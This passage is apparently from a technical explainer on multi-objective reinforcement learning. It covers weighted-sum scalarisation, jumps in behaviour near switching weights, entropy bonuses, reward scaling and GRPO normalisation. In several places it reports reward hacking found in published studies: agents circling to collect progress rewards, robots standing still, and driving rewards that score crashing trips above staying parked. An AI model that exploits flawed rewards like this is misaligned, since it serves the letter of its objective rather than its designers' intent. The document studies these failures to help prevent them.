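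Felten and colleagues similarly consider the policies in dents worth finding when the user has a nonlinear utility function, judges policies by expected utility and wants a deterministic policy.

### When is the average the right measure?

The choice between the two criteria depends on how people will use the policy. Roijers and colleagues recommend the utility of the expected return for a policy that will run many times and whose returns add up across runs, and *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) repeats this advice. The mine owner from the earlier example may be in this position. If moving the equipment is free and the clients can wait, the owner can use the two single-mineral sites equally often and average 5 tonnes of each mineral, which is better for every client than the 4 tonnes of each at the mixed site.

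A patient, by contrast, cares about their own outcome and gains nothing from a good average across all patients. Ding and colleagues give the example of a treatment plan that trades off the chance of a cure against side effects. Chouaki and colleagues add other decisions that people make only once or cannot reverse, such as sending out a rescue robot, allocating a government budget or responding to climate change.

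Even so, most research on reinforcement learning with several objectives uses the utility of the expected return. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, write that the field had largely overlooked expected utility and had not defined a set of optimal policies for it. They base their definition on first-order stochastic dominance, which compares the probabilities of different returns instead of their averages. A policy can dominate another only if it is no more likely to fall short of any given level of return. The mixture worth (11, 3.5) therefore doesn't dominate P4, because unlike P4 it can fall short of 10 on A.

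Roijers and colleagues point out that tossing a coin to decide a patient's treatment may be inappropriate or even unethical. Suppose one treatment usually works but has severe side effects, another is gentle but rarely works, and a third is moderate on both counts but lies slightly below the line between the other two. Giving each patient one of the first two at random could do better on average than the third, but no patient would receive the moderate treatment. If the doctors refuse to randomize, the moderate treatment is back on the Pareto front, and maximizing a weighted sum will never select it. Alternating between the first two might help if treatment continues for months, but not if it is a single operation.

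## Why does behaviour jump when a weight changes slightly?

If the weight on A in the running example rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the agent switches to a different policy and its return on B falls from 8 to 2. Its weighted sum rises by only 0.09, so someone monitoring that score during tuning would hardly notice a change.

### The score bends while the policy jumps

As before, let u be the weight on A, so that B has weight 1 − u. Each policy's score is then a straight line in u. Its height is the policy's return on B at u = 0 and its return on A at u = 1:

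P1: 8.5 − 4.5u

P2: 8 − 1.5u

P3: 2 + 10.5u

At each u, the agent picks the policy with the highest line. P4's line is never the highest, so we can leave it out. The highest pieces together form the upper envelope, which Roijers and colleagues describe as piecewise linear and convex, meaning it consists of straight pieces whose slopes increase from left to right. The switching weights are u = 1/6, where the lines of P1 and P2 cross, and u = 1/2, where those of P2 and P3 cross.

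| Weight u on A | Best policy | Return on A | Return on B | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/6 | P1 | 4 | 8.5 | falls from 8.5 to 7.75 |
| 1/6 to 1/2 | P2 | 6.5 | 8 | falls from 7.75 to 7.25 |
| 1/2 to 1 | P3 | 12.5 | 2 | rises from 7.25 to 12.5 |

The best score changes continuously with u, because two lines have the same height where they cross. But its slope jumps from −1.5 to 10.5 at u = 1/2. The slope of a policy's line is its return on A minus its return on B, so when the slope jumps, the agent's behaviour changes suddenly too.

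Suppose an engineer wants a return of 5 on B. A weight of 0.4 gives 8 and a weight of 0.6 gives 2, so the engineer repeatedly narrows the interval between them. The search approaches 1/2 without ever producing a 5. Even at exactly 1/2, P2 and P3 are tied, so the agent has no reason to pick the mixture that returns 5.

Each switching weight comes from a tie in one state. In the first state, the action that earns (5, 1) beats the one that earns (1, 5) by

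(1 + 4u) − (5 − 4u) = 8u − 4,

which is positive when u is above 1/2. In the second state, the action that earns (10, 1) beats the other by 6u − 1, which is positive when u is above 1/6. A task with more states can have more switching weights, and the agent may then go through many small changes instead of two noticeable ones. The theory doesn't say how large the jumps will be. They are large where the front has a long straight edge or a wide dent, as in Deep Sea Treasure, where the submarine skips eight treasures at once.

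Some tasks with continuous actions have no jumps at all. Imagine a robot that picks a speed v between 0 and 1, earning v for progress and −v² for energy use. If progress has weight u, the weighted sum is

uv − (1 − u)v²,

which is highest at v = u/(2(1 − u)) until the robot reaches full speed at u = 2/3. The best speed rises gradually because each increase in speed costs more energy than the one before.

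### Evenly spaced weights give unevenly spaced policies

Even without jumps, equal changes in weight can change behaviour by very different amounts. If we give the robot weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, its speeds are 0, 0.06, 0.13, 0.21, 0.33, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Four of the eleven weights leave it below a quarter of full speed, and another four all make it move at full speed. Das and Dennis pointed out in a 1997 article that evenly spaced weights do not give evenly spaced policies, even when the front bulges outwards everywhere.

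Behaviour jumps because each weight selects the point on the front whose slope matches it. Where the front is nearly straight, its slope hardly changes, so a small change in the weight moves the agent a long way along the front. A wide range of weights selects almost the same policy where the front bends sharply. Some weights match no slope on the front and select an endpoint, as happens with the robot when u is above 2/3. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) reports the same effect on a test front that bulges outwards.

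The running example is an extreme case because its front has only corners and straight edges. P2 is a single point on the front, but it is the best policy for a third of all weights. The edge from P2 to P3 makes up 77% of the front's length, but the points between its ends can be selected only when u = 1/2.

Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, compare the weight to a dial that moves the agent along the front at an uneven speed. They define the traversal speed as the distance the returns move along the front per unit of change in the weight. For the robot, it is about eleven times as high at u = 0.6 as at u = 0. Adding up the traversal speed from 0 to u gives the distance covered, and inverting that relation gives the weights for policies evenly spaced along the front. A similar calculation shows that robot speeds of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 require weights of 0, 0.33, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.67.

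In most tasks, nobody knows the traversal speed in advance, so SURF trains policies at several weights, measures the distances between neighbouring results, moves the weights to even out the gaps and repeats. Jiang, Huang and Chen report that it gave more even coverage than the other methods they tested on one-state problems, MO-Gymnasium tasks and language model alignment. But moving the weights works only if some weight produces the policies in each gap. In the running example, no set of weights would reliably produce a policy between P2 and P3.

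With three objectives, the possible weights form a triangle, and with more objectives they form a higher-dimensional shape. *SURFACE* (Jiang, Sattigeri and Chen, 2026) extends the method to these cases. Equal regions of weights can cover very unequal areas of the front, so the extended method estimates each area and moves weights towards the regions where policies are too sparse. A user can also ask for more policies in a chosen part of the front. The number of weights needed for a given accuracy grows quickly with the number of objectives. Under the paper's assumptions, the bound on the remaining error is proportional to N^(−2/(M−1)) for N weights and M objectives. Halving the bound takes about 1.4 times as many weights with two objectives and four times as many with five.

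### Why learning is unstable near a switching weight

Nearly all weights select a deterministic policy at a corner of the front. When corners tie exactly, the choice between them is left to chance. Lu and colleagues add that nobody can rely on such a tie in practice, because a tiny error in the weights makes one corner the only best policy.

A learning agent's estimates of what each action is worth also contain errors. At u = 0.49, the better action in the first state is worth only 0.08 more than the other. If the agent overrates the other action by more than that, it follows P3 instead of P2. This mistake lowers the weighted sum by only 0.12, but it lowers B by 6 units. As the estimates shift during training, the agent can switch back and forth between the two policies.

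The problem is worse for agents that learn a policy for every possible weight at once. Such an agent typically has one neural network that takes the weights as an extra input, so a user can change them without retraining. The network has to learn a function with sudden jumps, and small errors near each jump can change its target a lot.

Lu and colleagues demonstrated this on the running example. They trained MOQ, an earlier method that uses a plain weighted sum, and plotted its estimated value vectors as the weight moved from 0 to 1. The correct plot has only three points, at P1, P2 and P3. MOQ's estimates fluctuated randomly around these points and showed a gradual transition from P1 to P2 that doesn't exist. So an apparently smooth response to the weights can be an error in the network's estimates.

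### How a bonus for randomness removes the jump

Lu and colleagues add a bonus for randomness to the rewards. This bonus is a strongly concave function of the agent's action probabilities, so the average of two different sets of probabilities gets a bonus larger than the average of their two bonuses.

The bonus breaks every tie. If two different policies tied for the highest score with the bonus included, they would pick actions with different probabilities in some state that the agent can reach. A policy that used the average of those probabilities would get the average of their rewards but more than the average of their bonuses, so it would beat both. Each set of weights therefore has exactly one best value vector. Lu and colleagues also prove that this vector moves continuously as the weights change, and that every point on the new front is best for some set of weights.

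They use entropy as the bonus, which measures how unpredictable the agent's choice is. Let p be the probability of the A-favouring action in the first state, the one that earns (5, 1), and let a be the strength of the bonus. Up to a constant, the agent maximizes

p(8u − 4) + a[−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)].

The part in square brackets is the entropy, which is zero when the agent is certain what to do and highest when p = 0.5. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

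ln(p/(1 − p)) = (8u − 4)/a,

and therefore

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(8u − 4)/a)).

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The strength of the bonus determines how steep it is:

| Weight u on A | Chance of the A-favouring action, a = 1 | Chance of the A-favouring action, a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 40% | 2% |
| 0.49 | 48% | 31% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.51 | 52% | 69% |
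| 0.55 | 60% | 98% |

With a = 1, moving the weight from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the agent's behaviour only slightly. With a = 0.1, the behaviour still changes continuously, but so steeply that an engineer tuning the weight in steps of 0.1 would see a jump.

With the bonus, the weight also determines the mixing probability, which it cannot do in a plain weighted sum. The previous section's randomized policy worth (11, 3.5) takes the A-favouring action 75% of the time. With a = 1, a weight of about 0.637 gives that probability, and an error of 0.01 in the weight changes it by less than two percentage points. With a = 0.1, the required weight is about 0.514, and the same error can change the probability to 57% or 87%.

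Other strongly concave bonuses work too. For example, if the bonus is minus the sum of the squared action probabilities, p rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 around u = 1/2. Lu and colleagues chose entropy mainly because it is easier to compute. An agent can estimate it from sampled actions, which matters for robots with infinitely many possible actions.

Language model training often uses a related term, which penalizes the model for moving away from a reference policy. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Jiang and colleagues show in *SURF* that, with such a penalty, the weighted problem has a single solution that moves continuously with the weight. In the running example, the formula for p stays almost the same, but the reference policy sets its value at u = 1/2. If the reference takes the A-favouring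 action 10% of the time and the penalty has strength 1, the agent also does so 10% of the time at u = 1/2. The weight on A has to rise to about 0.77 before the two actions are equally likely.

This proof assumes finitely many states and actions, a reference policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, and an exact solution of the weighted problem. Training a language model only approximates that solution, so the model's behaviour could still change abruptly.

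### What the bonus costs

The bonus can lower the designer's weighted sum. At u = 0.45, P2 scores 7.33 without the bonus. An agent with a = 1 has value vector (8.52, 5.67) and scores 6.95, not counting the bonus. It takes the worse action 40% of the time in the first state and 15% of the time in the second. An agent with a = 0.1 loses only about 0.01.

A strong bonus also shrinks the range of behaviour that the weights can produce, because the agent hedges even when all the weight is on one objective. With a = 10, putting all the weight on A gives a return of 9.1 on A instead of 12.5, and putting it all on B gives 5.9 on B instead of 8.5.

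The continuity result applies only to the problem modified by the bonus. As the bonus shrinks, the modified problem gets closer to the original, but behaviour changes more sharply near the switching weight. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that users have to trade stability against expected performance. In their plots of the two-state problem, a bonus strength of 0.1 removed most of the fluctuations near the corners, and a strength of 0.5 almost perfectly matched the correct curve for the modified problem.

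### Tests on simulated robots

Lu and colleagues built the bonus into a new algorithm, CAPQL, which learns one policy for all weights. They tested it on four simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator: Hopper, Walker2D, HalfCheetah and Humanoid. They treated the usual rewards for moving forward, staying upright and saving effort as separate objectives instead of adding them up. They kept the weights fairly close to equal. For HalfCheetah, which has two objectives, each weight ranged from roughly 0.29 to 0.71.

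CAPQL reached higher average scores than MOQ and QEnv on all four robots, and it learned faster. MOQ and QEnv both use a plain weighted sum, but QEnv is more efficient. Each agent was trained with five random seeds and repeatedly tested on ten randomly chosen weights.

Part of this advantage may not come from the bonus. MOQ and QEnv need a finite list of actions, so they could choose from only five values for each dimension of the robot's action, or two on Humanoid. They also learned from a memory of 4,000 past steps, while CAPQL's held a million. A version of QEnv with continuous actions and most of CAPQL's training settings provides a fairer comparison. CAPQL still did better, and its results varied far less between random seeds.

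In the most direct test of the bonus, Lu and colleagues changed only its strength, trying 0.02, 0.07, 0.2 and 0.8 on Hopper. Stronger bonuses made learning faster and more consistent across seeds, but final performance dropped at 0.8. The best strength also depends on the task, since they used 0.2 for Hopper and only 0.005 for Humanoid.

These tests measured the average weighted score, so they don't show how smoothly the robots' behaviour responded to the weights. The best possible score changes gradually even where the best policy jumps. A smoother target could explain the more stable learning, but entropy bonuses also encourage exploration, which can help even an agent with only one objective.

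### When agents ignore the weights

An agent can also respond too little to a change in the weights. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) describes policies that receive the weights as an input but settle on a safe average behaviour whatever the weights are. A smooth response therefore doesn't show that such a policy has succeeded.

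They also found that, on simulated control tasks, the gradients of different objectives opposed each other in 36% to 53% of training steps, meaning that a small step in the best direction for one objective would make another worse. In the first state of the running example, the gradients oppose each other at every step. Raising the probability of the A-favouring action helps A and hurts B by the same amount, so the direction of training depends only on whether the weight is above or below 1/2.

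Ambadkar and colleagues add a penalty during training to stop their policy from ignoring the weights. They compare the policy's action probabilities at two nearby sets of weights and apply the penalty unless the difference is proportional to the distance between the weights. They report that their full method, which also changes how the objectives enter each training update, covers the front better than earlier methods.

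However, changing behaviour in proportion to the change in weight does not always maximise the weighted sum. In the running example, P2 is the best policy at both u = 0.2 and u = 0.4, but the penalty would push the agent to behave differently at these two values. It would also push the agent towards similar behaviour just below and just above u = 1/2, where the best policies are very different.

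## How does an objective with large or unbounded rewards crowd out the rest?

Scaling up the rewards on one objective changes the agent's policy in exactly the same way as scaling up that objective's weight by the same factor. An engineer can therefore let one objective take over by accident, for example by recording distances in metres instead of kilometres.

### Changing the units changes the weight

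Suppose someone multiplies every reward on A by c. The weighted sum of a policy's returns becomes

w_A × (c × return on A) + w_B × (return on B) = (c × w_A) × (return on A) + w_B × (return on B).

Multiplying the rewards by c has the same effect as multiplying the weight by c. If A has weight u and B has weight 1 − u, the agent behaves as if A still had its original rewards and a weight of

cu/(cu + 1 − u).

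With c = 10, a weight of 0.5 acts like 0.91, and a weight of 0.1 acts like 0.53. This squeezes the switching weights of the running example towards zero:

| Units of A | P1 is best | P2 is best | P3 is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | u below 1/6 | u from 1/6 to 1/2 | u above 1/2 |
| Ten times smaller | u below 1/51 | u from 1/51 to 1/11 | u above 1/11 |
| A hundred times smaller | u below 1/501 | u from 1/501 to 1/101 | u above 1/101 |

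With units ten times smaller, an engineer who tries weights of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 gets P3 every time.

Each weight in a weighted sum gives the relative importance of its objective, as Roijers and colleagues describe it, only if the objectives have comparable units. Otherwise, a weight is a conversion rate, such as points per kilowatt-hour, and a larger weight doesn't have to mean a more important objective. Only the ratios between weights affect the best policy. *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) used this to train ANYmal, a dog-sized walking robot, by fixing the cost of a fall at 1 and tuning all the other costs around it.

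Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, tested the effect of reward scale in a task with one decision, three actions and two objectives. When the two objectives had comparable rewards, the weighted sum led to a different action at each of three settings: equal weights, 0.9 on the first objective, and 0.9 on the second. After they multiplied the first objective's rewards by 20, the agent chose the action that earned the most on that objective at all three settings, even when its weight was only 0.1, which by the formula above acts like 0.69. Their algorithm, MO-MPO, limits how far each objective can move the policy in one update, regardless of the size of the rewards, and its policies did not change when the rewards were rescaled.

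*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) gives a more general rule, of which rescaling is the simplest case. If the recorded rewards are linear mixtures of the original ones, a weighted sum of the recorded rewards equals a weighted sum of the originals with different weights, some of which can be negative. For example, suppose a sensor meant to measure A records A − 0.5B. If this signal has a weight of 0.7 and B has a weight of 0.3, the real weight on B is 0.3 − 0.35 = −0.05, so the agent gets more reward by doing worse on B.

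Overlapping rewards have a similar effect. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that receives one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs. Both penalties count damage to the car, so damage has more weight than either penalty alone gives it.

### Spread matters more than level

PyTorch's *Debugging RL* warns that rewards on a much larger scale will dominate smaller ones. When choosing the best policy, the scale that matters is how much an objective's return differs between policies.

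Suppose the agent in the running example gets an extra 1,000 units of A at every step, whatever it does. With a discount factor of 0.5, this adds 2,000 to every policy's return on A. P2's return on A is now 2,006.5 and P3's is 2,012.5, but the difference is still 6, so the switching weight stays at 1/2. Huge rewards that every policy receives equally can disturb training, where variance matters, but they don't change which policy is best.

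Adding a constant to the reward does matter if some policies finish sooner than others. Without discounting, an extra reward of k per step adds k times the number of steps to the return, so policies with longer episodes gain more. In Deep Sea Treasure, the time objective is a constant reward of −1 per step. Adding 1 at every step would remove the penalty for taking longer.

Engineers sometimes add such a constant on purpose. *Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes a simulated car whose reward adds up terms for speed, steering, lane position and safety, with a penalty of 200 for a collision. The reward also includes a constant −0.1 per step to keep the car moving. By itself, the constant can help only if a moving car finishes its episode sooner than a waiting one. Without discounting, 2,000 steps at −0.1 add up to the same penalty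 as one collision. If the constant were −1 and a collision ended the episode, an immediate crash would be penalized less than driving on for more than 200 steps, unless the other rewards made up the difference.

### When does one objective decide everything?

Objective A takes over completely if even its smallest differences in return outweigh the largest possible differences in all the other objectives combined. To state this precisely, let g be the smallest nonzero difference in return on A between any two available policies. For every other objective i, let the spread Sᵢ be the difference between its highest and lowest return.

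Now take two policies X and Y, where X has the higher return on A. The difference between their weighted sums has one part from A and one from each of the other objectives. The part from A is at least w_A × g in favour of X. Objective i can favour Y by at most wᵢ × Sᵢ. So X always has the higher weighted sum if

w_A × g > w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + …,

where the right side covers every objective except A. If this condition holds, A decides every comparison in which it differs, and the other objectives only break ties. Dictionaries order words in the same way, since the second letter matters only when the first letters match.

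In the running example, the four deterministic policies return 4, 6.5, 10 and 12.5 on A, so g is 12.5 − 10 = 2.5. The spread on B is 8.5 − 2 = 6.5. The condition is 2.5u > 6.5(1 − u), which holds when u is above 0.72. Measuring A in units ten times smaller lowers this threshold to 0.21, and units a hundred times smaller lower it to 0.025.

The condition is conservative because it covers the worst case, in which the two policies closest together on A are also the furthest apart on B. No pair of policies here is both, so A already determines every comparison when u is above 0.61. P3, which scores highest on A, is already the best policy when u is above 0.5. An objective can therefore determine what the agent does without determining every comparison.

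If randomized policies are available, two policies can differ on A by as little as one likes, so g is zero and the condition fails. But A still decides every comparison in which the returns on A differ by more than

(w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + …)/w_A.

With equal weights and A in units a hundred times smaller, this threshold is only 0.065 of the original units of A.

Reducing the weight on A below about 0.056 to protect B makes B determine every comparison instead, because even the largest gap on A can no longer outweigh the smallest gap on B.

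### Small rewards add up

Spread depends on returns, which add up rewards over many steps. A reward of 0.01 per step, received forever, has a discounted return of 0.01/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99, that is 1, the same as a single immediate reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.999, it is 10. Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 to make the agent more far-sighted therefore also makes the steady reward ten times as important as the one-off reward.

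The engineers who trained ANYmal tuned the discount factor separately for each task, using 0.9988 for walking and 0.993 for getting up after a fall. Over an infinite horizon, a constant penalty per step adds up to about 833 times its one-step value in the walking task but only 143 times in the recovery task. They found that a high discount factor made the robot stand more naturally, because it penalized the effort of standing more than the effort of moving.

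Discounting also affects how much a reward counts against a later loss. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes agents that earned rewards for creating patterns on a grid but usually destroyed them later by accident. The experimenters kept the discount factor at 0.97 so that creating a pattern would still be worthwhile. If a pattern earns a reward of 1 and its destruction 20 steps later brings a penalty of 1, the net value is 0.46 with a discount factor of 0.97 but only 0.02 with 0.999.

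*Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) trained a robot with a main reward for being at a target at the end of the episode and penalties at every step, which were larger when it walked. Setting off later delayed the extra penalties for walking, so discounting made them smaller, while the main reward still came at the same time. The robot learned to wait until the last moment and then run to the target. The engineers added a small penalty for waiting far from the target.

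Published studies often leave out information that readers need to work out how much the rewards add up to. Knox and colleagues examined ten studies of self-driving cars in detail. Only one fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step length and conditions for ending an episode.

### What happens without a ceiling?

Suppose A has no upper limit and B is bounded, with spread S_B. Giving up all of B costs at most w_B × S_B, so it pays whenever the gain on A exceeds

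(w_B/w_A) × S_B.

For any positive weight on A, a finite gain in A can outweigh a given finite loss in B. Reducing the weight increases the gain required, but a large enough gain still outweighs the loss.

Suppose the first state in the running example has a third action that earns (x, 0), or x on A and nothing on B. At a weight of 0.01 on A, the best existing action earns (1, 5), so the new action is better if x is above 496. At a weight of 0.001, x has to be above 4,996, and at 0.0001, above 49,996. If rewards on A can grow without limit, some action eventually passes any of these thresholds.

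An objective with large rewards can crowd out the rest because a weighted sum has a constant exchange rate. One more unit of A is always worth w_A/w_B units of B, no matter how much A the agent already has or how little B is left. Roijers and colleagues give an example in which such a rate makes sense. A public transport system has to keep travel times and pollution low, and its planners convert both into money. Economists can estimate the cost of lost working time, and the operator buys pollution credits on an open market. The price changes from day to day, but an operator too small to affect it pays as much for the thousandth credit as for the first.

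In many trade-offs, no gain in one objective can make up for a severe enough loss in another. A town might accept slightly dirtier air for faster buses, but it would not accept unbreathable air, however fast the buses were. A fixed weight can't represent this preference if speed has no limit, but a nonlinear rule with diminishing returns on speed can.

Small chances of huge rewards have the same effect. The agent maximizes expected return, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of a reward of 500,000 counts as much as a certain reward of 500. At a weight of 0.01 on A, the agent would take an action that offers this gamble and nothing on B, even though it would get nothing on either objective in 999 out of 1,000 tries. Some gambles have an infinite expected value. If the agent wins 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, each possible prize adds 1 to the expected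 value, and the total grows without limit. Any positive weight on A then gives this gamble an infinite score, whatever happens to B.

A discount factor γ below 1 rules out these cases if the rewards are bounded. Lu and colleagues assume both, so an infinite return cannot occur in their theory. If no reward on A is larger than R in size, no return on A is larger than R/(1 − γ). This limit can still be very high. With R = 10, it is 20 at the running example's discount factor of 0.5 and 10,000 at 0.999. A bounded objective can still take over, because the takeover condition involves only finite numbers.

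Without discounting or a time limit, even small rewards can add up indefinitely. Knox and colleagues describe a common loophole in which an agent moves in circles, repeatedly collecting the same reward for progress without ever reaching its goal.

### Robots that stand still

Walking robots provide many examples of crowding out. Engineers usually reward a robot for following a commanded speed and penalize things like effort and jerky movements. A robot that stands still avoids most of these penalties. Each penalty may be small, but the right side of the takeover condition adds them up, and together they can outweigh the reward for walking.

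The engineers who trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot, found that it moved unnaturally when the penalties on the force and speed of its joints were low, and stood still when they were high. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports the same problem with another four-legged robot, which could learn to ignore the reward for following the commanded speed.

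Both teams solved the problem by starting with low penalties and raising them gradually. The ANYmal team multiplied the penalties by a factor that started at 0.3 and rose towards 1. For Solo12, the factor started at 0. The robots learned to walk first and refined their movements later. This suggests that walking was a better policy than standing still even under the full penalties. Training had got stuck on standing still because a robot that is just learning to walk moves clumsily, so it incurs the penalties without earning much reward for its speed.

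*Trajectory First* (2025) offers clearer evidence of the same thing. In a simulated task where a robot had to press a button, the experimenters sharply increased the penalty for collisions. With Domino, an existing algorithm that looks for several different solutions, the robot avoided the object completely and its returns fell to nearly zero. A new method that started training from successful movements still solved the task every time, with much higher returns, so pressing the button still had the higher weighted sum. A large penalty can therefore take over training even when it doesn't change which policy is best.

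Other penalties do change the best policy. Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run while using little energy, with a speed reward of at most 1 per step. If the weighted energy penalty is larger than the weighted speed reward, the best policy is to do nothing, and their agents learned to do nothing at extreme weights.

The experimenters also multiplied the effort penalty by 10. Agents trained with a weighted sum no longer reached high speeds, while agents trained with MO-MPO did. The combined results can be compared by hypervolume, the area measure from the Deep Sea Treasure studies. Its reference point was moved in proportion to the penalty, so the larger penalty alone should have made the area ten times larger. The area grew from 5.0 million to 26 million for the weighted sum, about half of the expected 50 million, and from 5.9 million to 69 million for MO-MPO. In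 principle, dividing the penalty's weight by 10 would have undone the change for the weighted sum, but engineers first have to notice that the scale is wrong.

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that poorly scaled rewards can produce high returns without success at the task, and it recommends tracking each reward separately. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) gives an example in which an AI agent ran experiments on a four-legged robot. In early experiments, the penalties nearly cancelled the rewards for following commands. Later experiments used larger weights and had higher total rewards. But the reward for following commands, divided by its weight, was similar across configurations, at about 0.88, so part of the apparent progress came from the larger weights.

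### Cars that crash and cars that stay parked

For a self-driving car, we can calculate how much progress makes up for a crash. Suppose a car earns k points per kilometre and loses C points for a crash, while a parked car earns nothing. Driving scores higher than staying parked if the car travels more than C/k kilometres per crash, on average. With 1 point per kilometre and a penalty of 100, a car that crashes every 101 kilometres scores higher than a parked one. If we want driving to score higher only when the car averages more than 100,000 kilometres per crash, we have to set the penalty at 100,000 points.

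Knox and colleagues applied this kind of test to published reward functions. They could do the calculation, without discounting, for nine of the ten studies they examined in detail. Seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher score to a trip that ends in a crash halfway than to staying parked. Even the strictest of the nine would score driving above staying parked for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as the estimate for drunk American teenagers. That estimate is rough, but an error in it is unlikely to explain such a large gap. One of the nine reward functions came from a racing game, where real-world safety doesn't apply.

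In these reward functions, the rewards for driving outweigh safety. The developer choeyunbeom describes a similar problem in an online log, where a car kept accelerating into curves because it collected about 2,000 points for speed before a crash and the crash penalty was only 500. The developer concluded that the agent had learned that crashing at high speed was worthwhile. This is plausible but unproven, because a net reward of about 1,500 points could still be less than the car would earn by finishing the track.

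Large penalties cause the opposite problem. *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes a planner that receives a penalty of 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) points for a collision at speed v. At its top speed of 6 metres per second, the penalty is 36,500 points. The penalty is only 4 points for each step spent standing still and 4 for a lane change. Cutting the chance of a top-speed collision by 1 in 1,000 therefore offsets the penalty for about nine steps of standing still. The predicted values also jumped near collisions, which made them hard to learn. The engineers trained the part for collisions separately from the rest and then added the two. This made learning easier but didn't change the relative sizes of the penalties.

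Knox and colleagues acknowledge that a large collision penalty can lead an agent to keep the car parked. The agent correctly learns that it doesn't yet drive well enough for a trip to be worthwhile, so it never gets the practice it needs. They suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent's driving improves, much as the robot engineers did.

Sony's developers had to find a similar balance for Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent that races against people in a video game. *Fast and Daring Wins the Race* explains that drivers become timid if the penalty for collisions is too large and dangerous if it is too small. Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line* reports that the agents were too combative, so the team changed the training settings and trained new ones in the week before a race. In Sony Interactive Entertainment's *Gran Turismo Sophy*, project lead Peter Wurman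 says that everyone had underestimated how hard this balance would be to strike.

*CaRL* (2025) describes a driving agent whose reward has no separate collision penalty. Instead, an infraction either ends the episode or multiplies the reward for completing the route by a factor less than one. If a crash ends the episode, the agent loses whatever reward it could still have earned. The agent did much better on a standard driving test than earlier agents with more complex rewards, but it also trained on 300 million samples, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

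### Is the agent just following its priorities?

One could argue that nothing has gone wrong in these cases, since the designers chose the rewards and weights and the agent maximizes the weighted sum. Knox and colleagues similarly think the term "reward hacking" unfairly blames the agent for correctly optimizing a flawed reward function.

The reply is right that if the weights are real prices, as in the transport example, an agent that gives up all of B for enough A is doing what its owner wants. But weights often don't express anyone's priorities. Knox and colleagues asked how the reward functions in their sample came about, and the teams behind eight studies answered. All eight had adjusted the weights or the rewards by trial and error until the agent behaved acceptably. Probably none of them would have defended the crash rates their numbers implied.

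People also find weights hard to choose. Abdolmaleki and colleagues note that knowing which objective matters more doesn't narrow down the sensible weights unless you also know the scale of each reward. Roijers and colleagues add that people setting weights have to judge hypothetical trade-offs, which can be much harder than choosing between actual alternatives.

Trial and error can correct a bad weight only for behaviour the designers see. The same exchange rate also applies to much larger gains on A, which may never come up during tuning. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the trial versions, and warn that people may then use its reward function in settings where it is untested.

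## Why does the reward with the most variance take over training, and does normalization stop it?

Which policy is best under a weighted sum depends on how much each objective's return differs between policies, but each small training step uses only the rewards of the outputs the agent has just produced. If one reward varies much more among those outputs than the others do, it determines most of the step. To counter this, developers of language models often normalize each reward by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This evens out the rewards' influence, but it also changes what the model learns to maximize.

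### How GRPO turns rewards into a learning signal

A common way to train language models is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from 2024 that compares each output with other outputs for the same prompt. Kim, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) explain in *DECOMPOSER* that GRPO therefore doesn't need the separate network that an older method, PPO, trains to estimate the value of an output. For each prompt, GRPO works as follows:

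1. The model writes a group of outputs, for example eight.
2. Each reward function scores every output, and the algorithm adds up the scores of each output, using weights if the developers have set any.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean total from each total and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the output's advantage.
4. The algorithm updates the model so that outputs with a positive advantage become more likely and outputs with a negative advantage become less likely. It limits the size of each update and penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference model.

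If four outputs have total rewards of 2, 4, 4 and 6, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Multiplying every reward in the sum by ten would leave these advantages unchanged, but multiplying only one of them by ten would change the advantages, because GRPO normalizes the total rather than each reward separately.

### Why variance acts like a weight

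Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, calculated how strongly each reward correlates with the advantage. Let σᵢ be the standard deviation of reward i within a group, and σ that of the total. Subtracting a mean and dividing by a positive number don't affect correlations, so a reward correlates with the advantage exactly as it does with the total. The covariance of reward i with the total is its own variance, σᵢ², plus its covariances with all the other rewards, which together we call Xᵢ. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives their Theorem 1:

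correlation of reward i with the advantage = (σᵢ² + Xᵢ)/(σᵢσ).

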